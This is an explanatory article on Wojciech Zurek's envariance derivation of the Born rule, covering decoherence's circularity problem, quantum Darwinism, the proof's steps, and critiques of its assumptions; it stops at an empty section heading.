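# Zurek's envariance: deriving the Born rule from symmetries of entanglement

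## The Born rule and why decoherence cannot justify it

The Born rule gives the probabilities of measurement results in quantum theory. The theory describes a system, such as an electron or an instrument, by a mathematical object called its quantum state, which assigns a number, the amplitude, to each possible measurement result. The probability of a result is the squared magnitude of its amplitude. Max Born proposed the rule in 1926. Textbooks list it among the theory's postulates, and no experiment has found a violation, as Schlosshauer and Fine note in *On Zurek's derivation of the Born rule*. Between 2003 and 2005, Wojciech Zurek, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argued that the rule need not be a postulate because it follows from a symmetry of entangled states that he named envariance. An easier derivation he had tried in 1998 was circular.

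### States and amplitudes

Take a system S with two distinguishable states, |s₁⟩ and |s₂⟩. The spin of an electron is an example: a suitable magnet sorts electrons into "up" and "down" and never into anything between. Quantum theory allows S to be in either state, and also in any combination

a|s₁⟩ + b|s₂⟩,

which physicists call a superposition. The amplitudes a and b are complex numbers, so each has a magnitude and an angle, its phase. The squared magnitudes add up to 1. If a = √(2/3) and b = √(1/3), the Born rule gives s₁ a probability of two thirds and s₂ a probability of one third.

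Experiments rule out the simple reading that S is really in one of the two states and nobody knows which. In *Decoherence, the measurement problem, and interpretations of quantum mechanics*, Schlosshauer illustrates this with electrons that pass one at a time through a screen with two slits. If each electron simply took one slit or the other, the pattern behind the screen would be the sum of two one-slit patterns, |ψ₁|² + |ψ₂|². The observed pattern is instead |ψ₁ + ψ₂|², where the amplitudes are added before squaring. Because amplitudes have phases, they can reinforce or cancel each other, an effect called interference.

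Now bring in a second two-state system, E, with states |ε₁⟩ and |ε₂⟩. The letter stands for "environment", though E may be a single particle. Suppose S and E interact in such a way that E ends up in ε₁ when S is in s₁, and in ε₂ when S is in s₂. If S starts in the superposition above, the pair ends up in the state

|Ψ⟩ = a|s₁⟩|ε₁⟩ + b|s₂⟩|ε₂⟩.

Unless a or b is zero, this state is entangled, meaning that the pair has a definite state but neither S nor E has a state vector of its own. In classical physics, by contrast, anyone who knows everything about a whole also knows everything about its parts.

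### An extra postulate

Between measurements, a quantum state changes according to the Schrödinger equation, which is deterministic, so the state now fixes the state at every later time, with no element of chance. The equation permits only "unitary" changes, which preserve the lengths of state vectors and the angles between them. These changes also turn superpositions into superpositions.

A measuring instrument is also a physical system. If it obeys the Schrödinger equation, its interaction with S produces an entangled state like Ψ, with one term for each possible reading, yet the experimenter sees only one reading. Textbooks account for this with two further postulates. The collapse postulate says that a measurement replaces the superposition with one of its terms, and the Born rule gives the probability of each outcome. Zurek (2007), in *Relative States and the Environment*, points out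 that collapse is the more awkward of the two. It contradicts the Schrödinger equation, since no unitary change can do what it requires. The Born rule has no obvious conflict with the rest of the theory, which contains no statement about probability, so we can at least ask whether it follows from something else.

The question is more pressing in Hugh Everett III's 1957 version of quantum theory, which has no collapse. On the many-worlds reading of his theory, every outcome occurs, each on its own branch of the universal state, and each branch contains an observer whose records show that outcome. In a theory with collapse, "two thirds" is the probability that one outcome will happen rather than the other. If both happen, it is hard to see what the number is a probability of. It is also hard to see why amplitudes should affect it, since Ψ has one branch for s₁ and one for s₂ whether |a|² is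 2/3 or 999/1000. Everett saw the problem and tried to derive the Born rule, but Zurek and others regard his strategy as flawed. Later attempts, including David Deutsch's argument from rational decision, have not settled the matter.

The older mathematical route to the Born rule is Andrew Gleason's 1957 theorem. Suppose that, in a space of three or more dimensions, we assign each direction a non-negative number that does not depend on which other directions we consider with it. If the numbers along every complete set of perpendicular directions add up to 1, they must follow the squared-amplitude formula or an average of such formulas. Schlosshauer and Fine report the common verdict that the theorem gives little physical insight into where the probabilities come from. Zurek (2009), in *Quantum Darwinism*, objects that it assumes from the outset that probabilities add, in a theory where amplitudes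 add.

### Decoherence and the circle

Decoherence seemed to offer a more physical source of probabilities. Air molecules and photons constantly strike real objects and become entangled with them, so interference in the objects can no longer be seen. H. Dieter Zeh and Zurek began to study this process in the 1970s. Ball (2026), in *Are the Mysteries of Quantum Mechanics Beginning To Dissolve?*, gives a decoherence time of about 10⁻³¹ seconds for a dust grain floating in air.

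Decoherence is usually described with the reduced density matrix. For someone who can measure S but not E, this matrix summarizes the state Ψ in four numbers arranged in a square. The diagonal entries are |a|² and |b|². The off-diagonal entries are ab*⟨ε₂|ε₁⟩ and its complex conjugate, where b* is the complex conjugate of b. The scalar product ⟨ε₂|ε₁⟩ measures how much the two environment states overlap. It is 1 for identical states and 0 for orthogonal states, which a measurement can tell apart with certainty. The off-diagonal entries govern interference, so interference in S fades as the two environment states become easier to tell apart.

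Schlosshauer uses a model that Zurek introduced in 1982 to show how quickly the overlap shrinks. S interacts with N two-state particles, each of which turns one way if S is in s₁ and the other way if S is in s₂. The total overlap is a product of N factors, most of them smaller than 1. If every particle starts in an equal superposition, the long-run average of the squared overlap is 2⁻ᴺ, which is about 10⁻¹⁵ for fifty particles. In the example above, this leaves a matrix with 2/3 and 1/3 on the diagonal and practically zero elsewhere, which is the matrix one would write down for a system that is already in either s₁ or s₂, but we don't know which, with odds of two to one.

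The resemblance is only formal and does not amount to a derivation of the Born rule, because the pair is still in the superposition Ψ, with both terms present. A worse problem is that using the matrix to summarise S already assumes the rule. Physicists obtain the matrix by "tracing out" E, which amounts to averaging over the states of E, and they justify this by showing that it yields the same expected value as the full state for every measurement on S alone. An expected value is an average over outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and those probabilities come from the Born rule. Schlosshauer states the condition openly when he says that the matrix contains all that an observer of S can learn, "assuming that the Born rule for quantum probabilities holds". Treating a tiny off-diagonal entry as negligible also depends on the rule, because the entry is negligible only in the sense that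 it shifts probabilities by a tiny amount.

In *What is achieved by decoherence?* (1997), Zeh warned against using conclusions drawn from the density matrix to support the probability interpretation that the matrix presupposes. Zurek's *Decoherence, Einselection, and the Existential Interpretation (the Rough Guide)* (1998) used this kind of reasoning. One of its arguments starts from a decohered matrix with equal diagonal entries. Exchanging the alternatives changes nothing, so they should be equally likely. Another argument is that decoherence removes interference, so ordinary either-or reasoning applies to the outcomes and their probabilities add, and Gleason's theorem then gives the Born rule. Zurek found this argument less convincing. Schlosshauer and Fine, citing Zeh, later wrote that any derivation of the Born rule from decoherence is open to the charge of circularity.

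The charge is sound but narrow. Decoherence remains valid as physics, since anyone who accepts the Born rule may use density matrices freely, but they can't be premises in an argument for the rule. Zurek accepted this, and in *Probabilities from Entanglement, Born's Rule from Envariance* (2005) he gave up both the trace and the reduced density matrix in his derivation. He kept the idea of exchanging equal alternatives but now applied it to the entangled state itself.

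### A list of outcomes without probabilities

Giving up those tools had a cost. Decoherence had also told physicists which outcomes a measurement can have, and without such a list there is nothing to assign probabilities to. The entangled state does not always provide one. When a and b are equal, Ψ is

(|s₁⟩|ε₁⟩ + |s₂⟩|ε₂⟩)/√2,

and a line of algebra turns this into (|+⟩|+⟩ + |−⟩|−⟩)/√2, where |+⟩ and |−⟩ are the sum and the difference of the two original states on each side, divided by √2. The same state therefore fits the question "s₁ or s₂?" and the question "plus or minus?" equally well. In decoherence theory the answer lies in the pointer states, the states that interaction with the environment leaves undisturbed. They take their name from the pointer on an instrument's dial, which has to stay where the measurement put it. Zurek needed to recover them without the Born rule.

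His argument uses one premise about measurement, that an immediate repetition gives the same result. Suppose two states of S, u and v, both survive an interaction that leaves a record in E, which starts out in the state ε₀:

|u⟩|ε₀⟩ → |u⟩|ε_u⟩ and |v⟩|ε₀⟩ → |v⟩|ε_v⟩.

Unitary change preserves the overlap between any two states. Before the interaction the overlap is ⟨u|v⟩, since E is in the same state in both cases. Afterwards it is ⟨u|v⟩ times the overlap of the two records. Hence

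⟨u|v⟩ = ⟨u|v⟩⟨ε_u|ε_v⟩.

If ⟨u|v⟩ is nonzero, dividing by it gives ⟨ε_u|ε_v⟩ = 1, so E ends up in the same state either way and holds no record. If the records differ even slightly, ⟨u|v⟩ must therefore be zero. For example, u = |s₁⟩ and v = (|s₁⟩ + |s₂⟩)/√2 have an overlap of about 0.71, so no interaction can leave both intact and also leave different traces of them. The possible outcomes of a repeatable measurement must therefore be mutually orthogonal, which textbooks assume as part of the collapse postulate.

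Zurek stresses that the argument uses only two values of the overlap, 0 and 1. These values correspond to certainty, so the argument does not assume probabilities. It resembles the proof of the no-cloning theorem, which forbids copying unknown quantum states, but it requires only a faint record rather than a perfect copy.

However, the argument shows only that outcomes form some orthogonal set, and which set depends on the particular interaction. Forces between objects mostly depend on distance, for instance, so the surroundings become correlated with position, and large things appear in definite places. Critics also object that the envariance proof itself does not single out a preferred set. The equation covers only states that survive exactly, while many real pointer states slowly degrade. Zurek ranks those with a test he calls the predictability sieve, which looks for the states whose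 entropy grows most slowly. He computes that entropy from the reduced density matrix, so the Born rule must be established before the test can be applied to realistic cases.

### Quantum Darwinism

A state that survives one act of copying can survive many. In his 1998 paper Zurek illustrated the consequence with a system that has left its mark on three two-state particles:

(|s₁⟩|000⟩ + |s₂⟩|111⟩)/√2.

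Reading any one of the three particles reveals whether S is in s₁ or s₂. If noise flips one of them, a majority vote still gives the right answer. Whether S is in the plus or minus state depends on the sign between |000⟩ and |111⟩, which no single particle carries and which a phase change in any one of the three can ruin. Repeated copying thus makes information about one set of states more robust while making information about the others more fragile. Zurek calls this quantum Darwinism, by analogy with natural selection, because the pointer states are the ones that can leave many copies.

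Zurek measures the number of copies by finding the smallest part of the environment that supplies nearly all the available information about S. If 2 percent is enough, there are about fifty independent records. In a model with an environment of fifty spins, this redundancy is high only for quantities very close to the pointer quantity.

People usually observe an object by catching some of the photons that have bounced off it. Two observers can agree about the object because they catch different photons and neither disturbs it. Photons preserve their record of the object well because they hardly interact with one another, whereas air molecules collide and scramble theirs. Ball reports that Zurek and Jess Riedel calculated in 2010 that sunlight imprints a dust grain's location about 10 million times within a microsecond. He adds that preliminary experiments support the prediction that a few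 fragments of the environment contain most of the information about an object.

The equations do not establish Ball's bigger conclusion, that a unique classical world has to emerge because all the imprints must be identical. The three-particle state above has two terms, or branches, and all the records agree within each one. Zurek declines to speculate about the reality of the other branches. Ball concedes that the account does not explain why one outcome occurs rather than another. Renato Renner, a physicist in Zurich, told him that there are feasible, though contrived, experiments in which observers cannot agree at all.

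Zurek began with decoherence, went on to redundant records, and reached envariance late. In the logical order he set out in 2009, the Born rule comes in the middle. Repeatability determines what the outcomes can be, and envariance then gives their probabilities. Only after that may one use reduced density matrices and the entropies calculated from them, which he uses to count records in the environment. His book *Decoherence and Quantum Darwinism* (2025) follows the logical order. The second and third chapters lay the foundations, with the Born rule in the third, the second part covers decoherence, and chapters seven and eight cover quantum Darwinism. If the derivation in the third chapter failed, every calculation in the later chapters would still be valid, but would have to assume the Born rule as a postulate, as textbooks do.

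## Zurek's proof, step by step

Zurek published the proof in 2003 and restated it in 2005 with explicit assumptions. He first shows that phases cannot affect what happens in S alone, then that equal amplitudes give equal probabilities. Finally, he reduces the case of unequal amplitudes to the equal case by splitting each term into parts with equal amplitudes and counting the parts.

### Envariance

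Suppose that S and E are in a joint state |ψ⟩, and that an operation on S alone turns it into a different joint state |η⟩:

(u_S ⊗ 1)|ψ⟩ = |η⟩.

The 1 means that the operation leaves E alone. If some operation on E alone then brings the first state back,

(1 ⊗ u_E)|η⟩ = |ψ⟩,

the state |ψ⟩ is envariant under u_S. The word was short for "environment-assisted invariance", and Zurek later changed this to "entanglement-assisted invariance". An ordinary symmetry needs no assistance: a quarter turn leaves a square looking as it did. Here the first operation really does change the joint state, and a second operation, perhaps a long way off, repairs it.

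A fully specified classical pair never behaves like this. Zurek (2022) illustrates the difference in *Quantum Theory of the Classical* with a dime and a nickel. If both show heads and someone turns the dime over, nothing done to the nickel will bring back two heads. Something similar to envariance appears only when we know less. If we know only that the coins match, turning the dime spoils the match and turning the nickel restores it. This restores only our incomplete description, because both coins are now the other way up, whereas an entangled pair recovers its complete quantum state.

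### What the proof assumes

The proof starts from quantum theory without collapse, which Zurek's 2005 paper sums up in four axioms. The universe consists of systems. A vector of length 1 represents the completely known state of a system. The joint states of several systems are vectors in the tensor product of their separate spaces, which is what makes entanglement possible. States change according to the Schrödinger equation. None of the axioms mentions probability. The paper then adds three "facts":

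- **Fact 1.** A unitary operation has to act on S to change the state of S.
- **Fact 2.** The state of S is all one needs, and all one has, to predict the results of measurements on S, including their probabilities.
- **Fact 3.** The state of a larger system that contains S is all one needs, and all one has, to determine the state of S.

Here "the state of S" means whatever determines the results of measurements on S alone. It cannot mean a state vector, since an entangled S has none. In 2005 Zurek introduced the facts as additional assumptions that readers might find obvious. By 2022 he held that they followed from quantum theory.

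### Phases drop out

Any pure state of two systems has a Schmidt form, a sum of paired terms in which the states on each side are mutually orthogonal. With two terms it is

a|s₁⟩|ε₁⟩ + b|s₂⟩|ε₂⟩.

An operation on S can multiply |s₁⟩ by a phase factor e^{iφ} and leave |s₂⟩ alone, so the first amplitude becomes e^{iφ}a. An operation on E that multiplies |ε₁⟩ by e^{−iφ} cancels the factor, so the state is envariant under changes of phase. This requires the states in each set to be orthogonal, because otherwise no unitary operation could change the phase of one term and leave the other alone.

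After both operations the joint state is the same as at the start, so by fact 3 the state of S is too. The second operation did not act on S, so by fact 1 it did not change the state of S. The first operation therefore cannot have changed it either, even though it acted on S. By fact 2, no measurement on S alone can reveal the phase, and the probabilities can depend only on the magnitudes |a| and |b| and on the states that go with them.

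Zurek gave a second reason in *Environment-Assisted Invariance, Causality, and Probabilities in Quantum Physics* (2003). Someone holding E can change these phases from any distance, so if a measurement on S could detect the change, they could send messages faster than light. Either argument gives the main effect of decoherence, the loss of phase information in S, without using a reduced density matrix.

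### Equal amplitudes

Now let the amplitudes be equal:

|ψ⟩ = (|s₁⟩|ε₁⟩ + |s₂⟩|ε₂⟩)/√2.

A swap on S exchanges |s₁⟩ and |s₂⟩, which gives

|η⟩ = (|s₂⟩|ε₁⟩ + |s₁⟩|ε₂⟩)/√2.

A counterswap on E exchanges |ε₁⟩ and |ε₂⟩. The result is (|s₂⟩|ε₂⟩ + |s₁⟩|ε₁⟩)/√2, which is |ψ⟩ with its terms in the other order.

*Quantum probabilities from quantum entanglement* (Harris, Bouchard and colleagues, 2015), which Zurek co-wrote, sets out the rest of the proof as a chain of five equalities. Below, p(s₁ in ψ) is the probability of finding s₁ when the pair is in state ψ.

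1. p(s₁ in ψ) = p(s₁ after swap and counterswap). The joint state is the same in both cases, so the predictions are too (facts 2 and 3).
2. p(s₁ after swap and counterswap) = p(s₁ in η). The counterswap acted only on E, so it made no difference to S (fact 1).
3. p(s₁ in η) = p(ε₂ in η). In η these two states are partners, and whoever finds one is certain to find the other (perfect correlation).
4. p(ε₂ in η) = p(ε₂ in ψ). The swap acted only on S, so it made no difference to E (fact 1 again).
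5. p(ε₂ in ψ) = p(s₂ in ψ). In ψ the partner of ε₂ is s₂ (perfect correlation again).

So p(s₁) = p(s₂), and since one of the two must occur, each is 1/2. Links 3 to 5 together show that a swap exchanges the two probabilities, whatever the amplitudes. Only link 1 requires equal amplitudes, because the counterswap must restore the original state. Zurek (2011), in *Entanglement Symmetry, Amplitudes, and Probabilities*, describes the probabilities as "exchanged yet unchanged". With N terms of equal amplitude, the argument applies to every pair, so each outcome has probability 1/N.

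Zurek's 2003 paper did not include links 3 to 5. He instead assumed that when two states trade places in the state vector, their probabilities "get re-labeled", an assumption he called a bit pedantic. His 2005 paper gives three proofs. The chain above follows the third, which borrows Howard Barnum's idea of using perfect correlation and derives the relabeling.

The other two proofs assume a direct connection between symmetry and probability. One assumes that two outcomes are equally probable if swapping them leaves the state of S unchanged. The other assumes that they are equally probable if every unitary operation on the states in question leaves the state of S unchanged, including operations that turn s₁ into a superposition of s₁ and s₂. Equal-amplitude states also meet this stricter condition, because an operation on E can undo any such operation on S.

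Zurek later explained why symmetry under a swap is not enough to show that two outcomes are equally probable. If an atom is in an equal superposition of its ground state and an excited state, exchanging the two states leaves the superposition unchanged, yet their energies differ. The symmetry alone therefore doesn't rule out that their probabilities differ too. Perfect correlation does, because partners that always occur together must have the same probability. They need not have the same energy, so link 3 fails if we replace probability with energy.

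### Laplace's cards

The idea of getting probabilities from swaps is much older than quantum theory. Pierre-Simon Laplace's principle of indifference assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when we have no reason to prefer one. Suppose a player has two cards face down and knows that exactly one is a spade. Swapping them makes no difference to the player, so each card has probability 1/2 of being the spade. But the swap does change the order of the cards, so the symmetry lies in the player's ignorance. Zurek objects that this approach assumes ignorance to derive probabilities, which are themselves a measure of ignorance.

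In the entangled case, the observer can know the joint state perfectly, and the swap leaves the physical state of S unchanged. The second of the 2005 proofs also relies on operations that create superpositions, and no shuffle can turn a deck of cards into superpositions of cards. Zurek keeps Laplace's arithmetic, in which a probability is the number of favorable cases divided by the number of equally likely ones. He prefers it to defining probability as a long-run frequency because that definition needs an infinite series of trials, which nobody has. The contrast with Laplace is fair as far as the symmetry goes, but fact 2 presupposes that S has probabilities at all.

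### Why an isolated superposition will not do

It would be simpler to apply the swap to S alone, without an environment. But take an isolated system in the state

(|1⟩ + |2⟩ − |3⟩ + |4⟩)/2.

The four amplitudes in (|1⟩ + |2⟩ − |3⟩ + |4⟩)/2 have the same magnitude. Swapping |2⟩ and |3⟩ moves the minus sign and gives (|1⟩ + |3⟩ − |2⟩ + |4⟩)/2. This is orthogonal to the original state, so a single suitable measurement can tell the two apart with certainty. Relative phases are therefore detectable in an isolated system. Once each of the four states is paired with its own orthogonal state of E, nobody with access to S alone can tell which of the two superpositions S was in before the pairing.

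The Born rule also applies to measurements on isolated systems, so the proof must cover them too. Zurek argues that measuring such a system entangles it with the instrument and then with the instrument's surroundings. An observer who expects this can work out the entangled state in advance and apply the argument to it.

### Unequal amplitudes

The equal-amplitude case alone does not single out the Born rule. *Summing to Uncertainty* (Zhang, 2026) gives a rival rule for two outcomes, in which probabilities are proportional to the fourth power of the amplitude's magnitude. This rule agrees with the Born rule when the amplitudes are equal, but gives probabilities of 4/5 and 1/5 when the squared amplitudes are 2/3 and 1/3. Fine-graining is the step that excludes it.

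Take the state

|ψ⟩ = √(2/3)|s₁⟩|ε₁⟩ + √(1/3)|s₂⟩|ε₂⟩.

A swap followed by a counterswap now gives √(1/3)|s₁⟩|ε₁⟩ + √(2/3)|s₂⟩|ε₂⟩. This is a different state because the amplitudes have been exchanged, so link 1 no longer holds.

Suppose, though, that E has at least three dimensions. Then we can write |ε₁⟩ as (|e₁⟩ + |e₂⟩)/√2, a sum of two orthogonal states, and rename |ε₂⟩ as |e₃⟩. Since √(2/3) divided by √2 is √(1/3), the state becomes

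|ψ⟩ = √(1/3) (|s₁⟩|e₁⟩ + |s₁⟩|e₂⟩ + |s₂⟩|e₃⟩).

Nothing physical has happened yet. This is the same vector in different notation, and all three amplitudes are equal. But |s₁⟩ occurs twice, so no operation on S alone can exchange the first and third terms and leave the second as it was. Zurek therefore brings in a third system, C, and lets it interact with E so that C ends up in |c₁⟩, |c₂⟩ or |c₃⟩ according to the state of E:

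√(1/3) (|s₁c₁⟩|e₁⟩ + |s₁c₂⟩|e₂⟩ + |s₂c₃⟩|e₃⟩).

If we treat S and C as one system, this is a Schmidt form with three equal terms. We can swap any two of them, so each has probability 1/3. The state s₂ occurs only in the third term, so p(s₂) = 1/3. Since s₁ is the only alternative, p(s₁) = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The interaction between C and E did not act on S, so by fact 1 these are also the probabilities in the original state. The argument only requires that the interaction be possible, even if nobody carries it out.

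The square in the Born rule comes from Pythagoras's theorem. If we split a vector into n perpendicular parts of equal length, each part has 1/√n of the original length. A component with amplitude √(n/M) therefore splits into n parts of amplitude √(1/M), so the number of equal parts is proportional to the square of the amplitude.

This also answers the worry that one could get any probability by splitting terms differently. If we had also split |ε₂⟩, there would be four terms, with amplitudes √(1/3), √(1/3), √(1/6) and √(1/6). We cannot envariantly swap terms of unequal amplitude, so we would have no reason to give each of the four a probability of 1/4.

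In general, suppose that outcome k has amplitude √(m_k/M), up to a phase, where the m_k are whole numbers that add up to M. Fine-graining gives M equal terms, of which m_k belong to outcome k, so

p(s_k) = m_k/M = |a_k|².

Zurek objects to Gleason's theorem because it assumes that probabilities add, so he avoids adding the m_k probabilities. In the example he subtracted 1/3 from 1 instead, and his 2005 paper extends this method to any number of terms. With N equal terms, the probability that the last one does not occur is 1 − 1/N. Given that it does not, the other N − 1 are still interchangeable, so the next one does not occur with probability 1 − 1/(N − 1). The probability that neither occurs is the product, (N − 2)/N. Continuing until n terms are left gives n/N, the same result as addition.

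### Irrational weights

Some squared amplitudes are irrational, so they can't be written as fractions of whole numbers. For example, if |a|² is 1/√2, or 0.7071…, then |b|² is 0.2929…, and no division into equal parts gives these values exactly. Zurek's strategy is to bound the probability above and below by rational numbers.

We call a term's squared amplitude its weight. We split the s₁ term into seven parts of weight 0.1 and a leftover of about 0.0071, and the s₂ term into two parts of weight 0.1 and a leftover of about 0.0929. We can swap the nine equal parts with one another, so they all have the same probability, q. The two leftovers have a combined weight of exactly 0.1, so we can split one of the nine parts into two pieces whose weights match theirs. We can swap each piece with its matching leftover, so the two are equally probable. If probabilities add, the leftovers together have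 the same probability as the part we split, which is q. The total probability is then 10q = 1, so q = 1/10.

The outcome s₁ consists of seven parts and one leftover. If no probability is negative, the leftover has a probability between 0 and 1/10, so p(s₁) lies between 7/10 and 8/10. Using parts of weight 1/1000 narrows this to between 707/1000 and 708/1000. As the parts shrink, 1/√2 is the only value that stays within the bounds. Smaller parts require auxiliary systems with more dimensions, so Zhang holds that the proof strictly requires infinitely many.

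Zhang also argues that Zurek is not entitled to this step. Zurek states only the assumption that the probabilities of an event and its complement sum to 1. Zhang says Zurek can use this to derive additivity for outcomes with rational probabilities, but the squeeze also requires it for irrational weights. To show the gap, Zhang proposes a rule that follows the Born rule when a squared amplitude is rational and otherwise assigns the value √2, "or any irrational number". Zhang says this rule satisfies Zurek's assumption.

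It does not, because in a state with two outcomes, if one weight is irrational the other is too. Both outcomes would then get √2, and the sum would be about 2.83 instead of 1. No other irrational number works either, because two equal values that sum to 1 must each be 1/2, which is rational.

Zhang's conclusion is still partly right, because the complement rule alone does not determine the probabilities of events with irrational weight. One could assign each of these events a probability of 1/2 and every event of rational weight its Born probability. This is not the Born rule, yet no probability is negative, and the probabilities of an event and its complement always sum to 1.

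But besides using the complement rule, Zurek multiplied conditional probabilities when he removed the terms one by one. Let A and B be two outcomes that exclude each other. The probability of A is the probability of "A or B" times the probability of A given "A or B", and the same goes for B. Given "A or B", one of them is certain to have occurred, so the two conditional probabilities sum to 1. Therefore p(A) + p(B) = p(A or B), whatever the amplitudes. The squeeze depends on this additivity, which also excludes the repaired rule. Under that rule, two outcomes of irrational weight could each have probability 1/2 while "one or the other" had probability 0.3.

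The proof therefore works in the irrational case, but Zhang is right at least that it needs assumptions about how probabilities behave as well as envariance. In 2011 Zurek took a simpler approach and explicitly assumed that probabilities vary continuously with the state.

### From counting back to amplitudes

The main purpose of the 2011 paper was to run the argument in reverse. Suppose four copies of a system are each prepared in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, then measured. There are sixteen possible sequences of results, each with amplitude 1/4. They can all be swapped with one another, so each has probability 1/16. A counter then records only the number of 1s. Six of the sequences contain two 1s, so the part of the state with a count of two is the sum of six perpendicular vectors of length 1/4, and its length is √6/4, or √(6/16). The amplitude of a count is thus the square root of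 the fraction of equally likely sequences that produce it.

The same counting addresses an old problem for many-worlds theories, the "maverick" branches in which the results differ greatly from the Born rule's predictions. A sequence of all 0s is as likely as any other single sequence, but in a long run, sequences with roughly equal numbers of 0s and 1s vastly outnumber the mavericks, so a maverick result is very unlikely. Zurek points out that earlier attempts to derive the rule from frequencies could not use this argument because they had no independent proof that the sequences were equally likely.

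## The assumptions behind the proof and the laboratory tests of them

Schlosshauer and Fine examined the proof as Zurek published it in 2003, before he set out his three facts. They considered the approach promising and wanted to know what it took for granted. Unequal amplitudes reduce to a counting argument, so they concentrated on the case of two equal amplitudes. They found four assumptions there:

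1. The outcome assumption: the probability of a measurement result is the probability of the matching eigenstate, the state in which that result is certain.
2. The locality assumption: the probabilities for S depend only on local properties of S, and the joint state fixes those properties.
3. The pairing assumption: in a Schmidt form, each state of S is exactly as probable as its partner in E.
4. The independence assumption: an envariant operation on E alone leaves the probabilities for S unchanged, and the same holds with S and E exchanged.

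Unlike the other three assumptions, the outcome assumption has caused little dispute. Harris and colleagues treat it as a special case of pairing, because once an instrument has interacted with S, each state of the instrument is a record of the state of S it is paired with.

### Can an action on E change the odds for S?

Links 2 and 4 in the chain of equalities rest on the independence assumption, which Zurek justified by envariance. Schlosshauer and Fine replied that envariance is not enough to justify it. They accept the argument about phases, which needs only the locality assumption. The same reasoning about swaps shows that whether s₁ is paired with ε₁ or ε₂ is not a property of S. In their view, it does not show that swapping the states of E leaves the probabilities for S unchanged.

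Suppose a rule always gave probability 0.7 to whichever state of S is paired with ε₁. In the original state, s₁ would have probability 0.7. A swap on S would give 0.7 to s₂, and the counterswap on E would return it to s₁. The joint state would still be envariant, because envariance is a property of vectors, and each state of S would still be as probable as its partner in E. Yet equal amplitudes would not give equal probabilities. Envariance alone cannot exclude this rule, so Schlosshauer and Fine are right on that point.

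Schlosshauer and Fine also hold that independence does not follow from the locality assumption, but their case for this is weaker. They count as local only those properties that envariant operations cannot affect. If the probabilities for S depend only on such properties, no envariant operation on E can change them. The swap could then matter only through some effect that leaves no trace in the joint state, which is impossible in a theory where the state is a complete description. Herbut defends the assumption in much the same way in *Complete "Born's rule" from "environment-assisted invariance" in terms of pure-state twin unitaries*. He defines a local property of S as one that nothing done to E can change, and he considers it natural to try the idea that probability is local in this sense. Zurek's 2005 paper made the premise explicit in facts 1 and 2, and Schlosshauer and Fine acknowledged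 that his facts match what they had identified.

Barnum, in *No-signalling-based version of Zurek's derivation of quantum probabilities*, justifies links 2 and 4 differently, using the no-signalling principle that nobody can send a message to one system by acting only on another. Under the invented rule, someone holding E could do so, since a swap there would change the odds for s₁ from 0.3 to 0.7. Barnum applies the principle once in each direction to get the two links, and credits Jerry Finkelstein with the idea. He argues for pairing in a similar way. If measuring S cannot affect the odds for E, then finding s₁ and finding ε₁ are two ways of finding the same term, |s₁⟩|ε₁⟩. His version does not need Zurek's assumption that swapped states exchange their probabilities. Barnum considers that assumption stronger than it looks, because without restrictions it would make the outcomes of any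 equal-amplitude superposition equally probable, even without an environment.

The no-signalling principle also has drawbacks. Zurek at first presented his derivation as "an appeal to causality", but came to regard causality as a more demanding assumption than envariance. Schlosshauer and Fine agree that relying on causality would be undesirable because, strictly speaking, quantum theory alone does not forbid faster-than-light messages. Barnum's principle is also broader than relativity's ban on such messages, since it covers systems that are side by side. Barnum has another argument for the principle within the many-worlds view. Once an observer has recorded a result, a later operation on S that changed the result's probability would change the probability of something that had already happened.

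### Putting probabilities in

The pairing assumption follows from the Born rule in a one-line calculation. But Schlosshauer and Fine point out that without the rule, nothing connects the term |s₁⟩|ε₁⟩ with a probability, so the assumption is an addition to the theory. They think every derivation of the rule needs such an addition, because one has to "put probabilities in to get probabilities out" of a theory.

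This charge is milder than the charge of circularity against Zurek's 1998 argument, because the four assumptions presuppose that outcomes have probabilities and restrict how these behave, but do not contain the Born rule. The rival fourth-power rule also satisfies them, because it depends only on the magnitudes of the Schmidt amplitudes, it gives partners the same probability, and no operation on E alone changes its values. Fine-graining excludes this rule, because the probabilities of the finer outcomes must add up to those of the coarser ones.

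Zurek's answer was to assume no probability except 1, for outcomes that are certain. Harris and colleagues, who include Zurek, take this argument from his 2005 paper. In the state ψ, whoever finds s₁ is certain to find ε₁ in a further measurement on E, and vice versa. The probability of finding both is therefore p(s₁) × 1 and also p(ε₁) × 1, so p(s₁) = p(ε₁).

The certainty comes from ψ having no term |s₁⟩|ε₂⟩. Harris and colleagues admit that treating a term of zero amplitude as impossible already assumes a small part of the Born rule, and they repeat an argument of Zurek's that removes this assumption. Suppose there are N terms of zero amplitude. They are swappable, so each has the same probability p, and their total probability is Np. Merging two of them into one doesn't change the state, because zero times any vector is zero. The N − 1 remaining terms have a total probability of (N −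 1)p, which must equal Np, so p is zero. This argument works, but it relies on adding probabilities.

Harris and colleagues say that their premises follow from the axioms of quantum theory without collapse, among which they count repeatability, and so are not extra assumptions. But none of these axioms implies that an outcome has a probability between 0 and 1.

Mohrhoff presses this point in *Probabilities from Envariance?*. He accepts that swappable states are equally probable if they have probabilities, but objects that the "if" "comes out of the blue". He then tries to justify it. If s₁ and s₂ exclude each other and leave no third possibility, the statements "S is in s₁" and "S is in s₂" cannot both be true or both be false. Yet by symmetry they must have the same status, so for the moment they are neither true nor false. In Zurek's scheme such a statement becomes true or false when a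 lasting record exists, and since nobody can predict the record, it makes sense to assign probabilities. But Zurek uses decoherence to explain why some records last, and the mathematics of decoherence presupposes the Born rule, so Mohrhoff concludes that the repaired proof is circular.

The repeatability argument resolves part of this, because it yields mutually exclusive outcomes without a density matrix, but it does not cover imperfect real-world records. Mohrhoff's solution is to treat quantum states as algorithms for calculating the probabilities of results rather than as real things that evolve, so in his view there is nothing deeper from which to derive probability.

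Herbut rebuilt the proof to use as few such assumptions as possible. He uses "twin unitaries", a pair of operations, one on S and one on E, that change the joint state in the same way. Applying one and then the inverse of the other restores the state, which is envariance in another form. This lets him avoid the Schmidt form and the pairing assumption that comes with it. He says he still has to assume that local probabilities exist and that they add.

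Herbut also wanted a more general result. Zurek's proof gives probabilities only for Schmidt states, and it extends to isolated systems through the entanglement that a measurement creates. In *Zurek's envariance derivation of Born's rule and measurement*, Herbut (2013) makes that step explicit by requiring each pointer position of the instrument to have the same probability as the result it indicates. Real instruments have finitely many pointer positions, each covering many states, so he again needs probabilities to add. He notes that additivity over all possible events already yields the Born rule through Gleason's theorem. Envariance is therefore not logically necessary in this general version, but Herbut values it for showing how entanglement gives rise to the rule.

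### A state that singles out no outcomes

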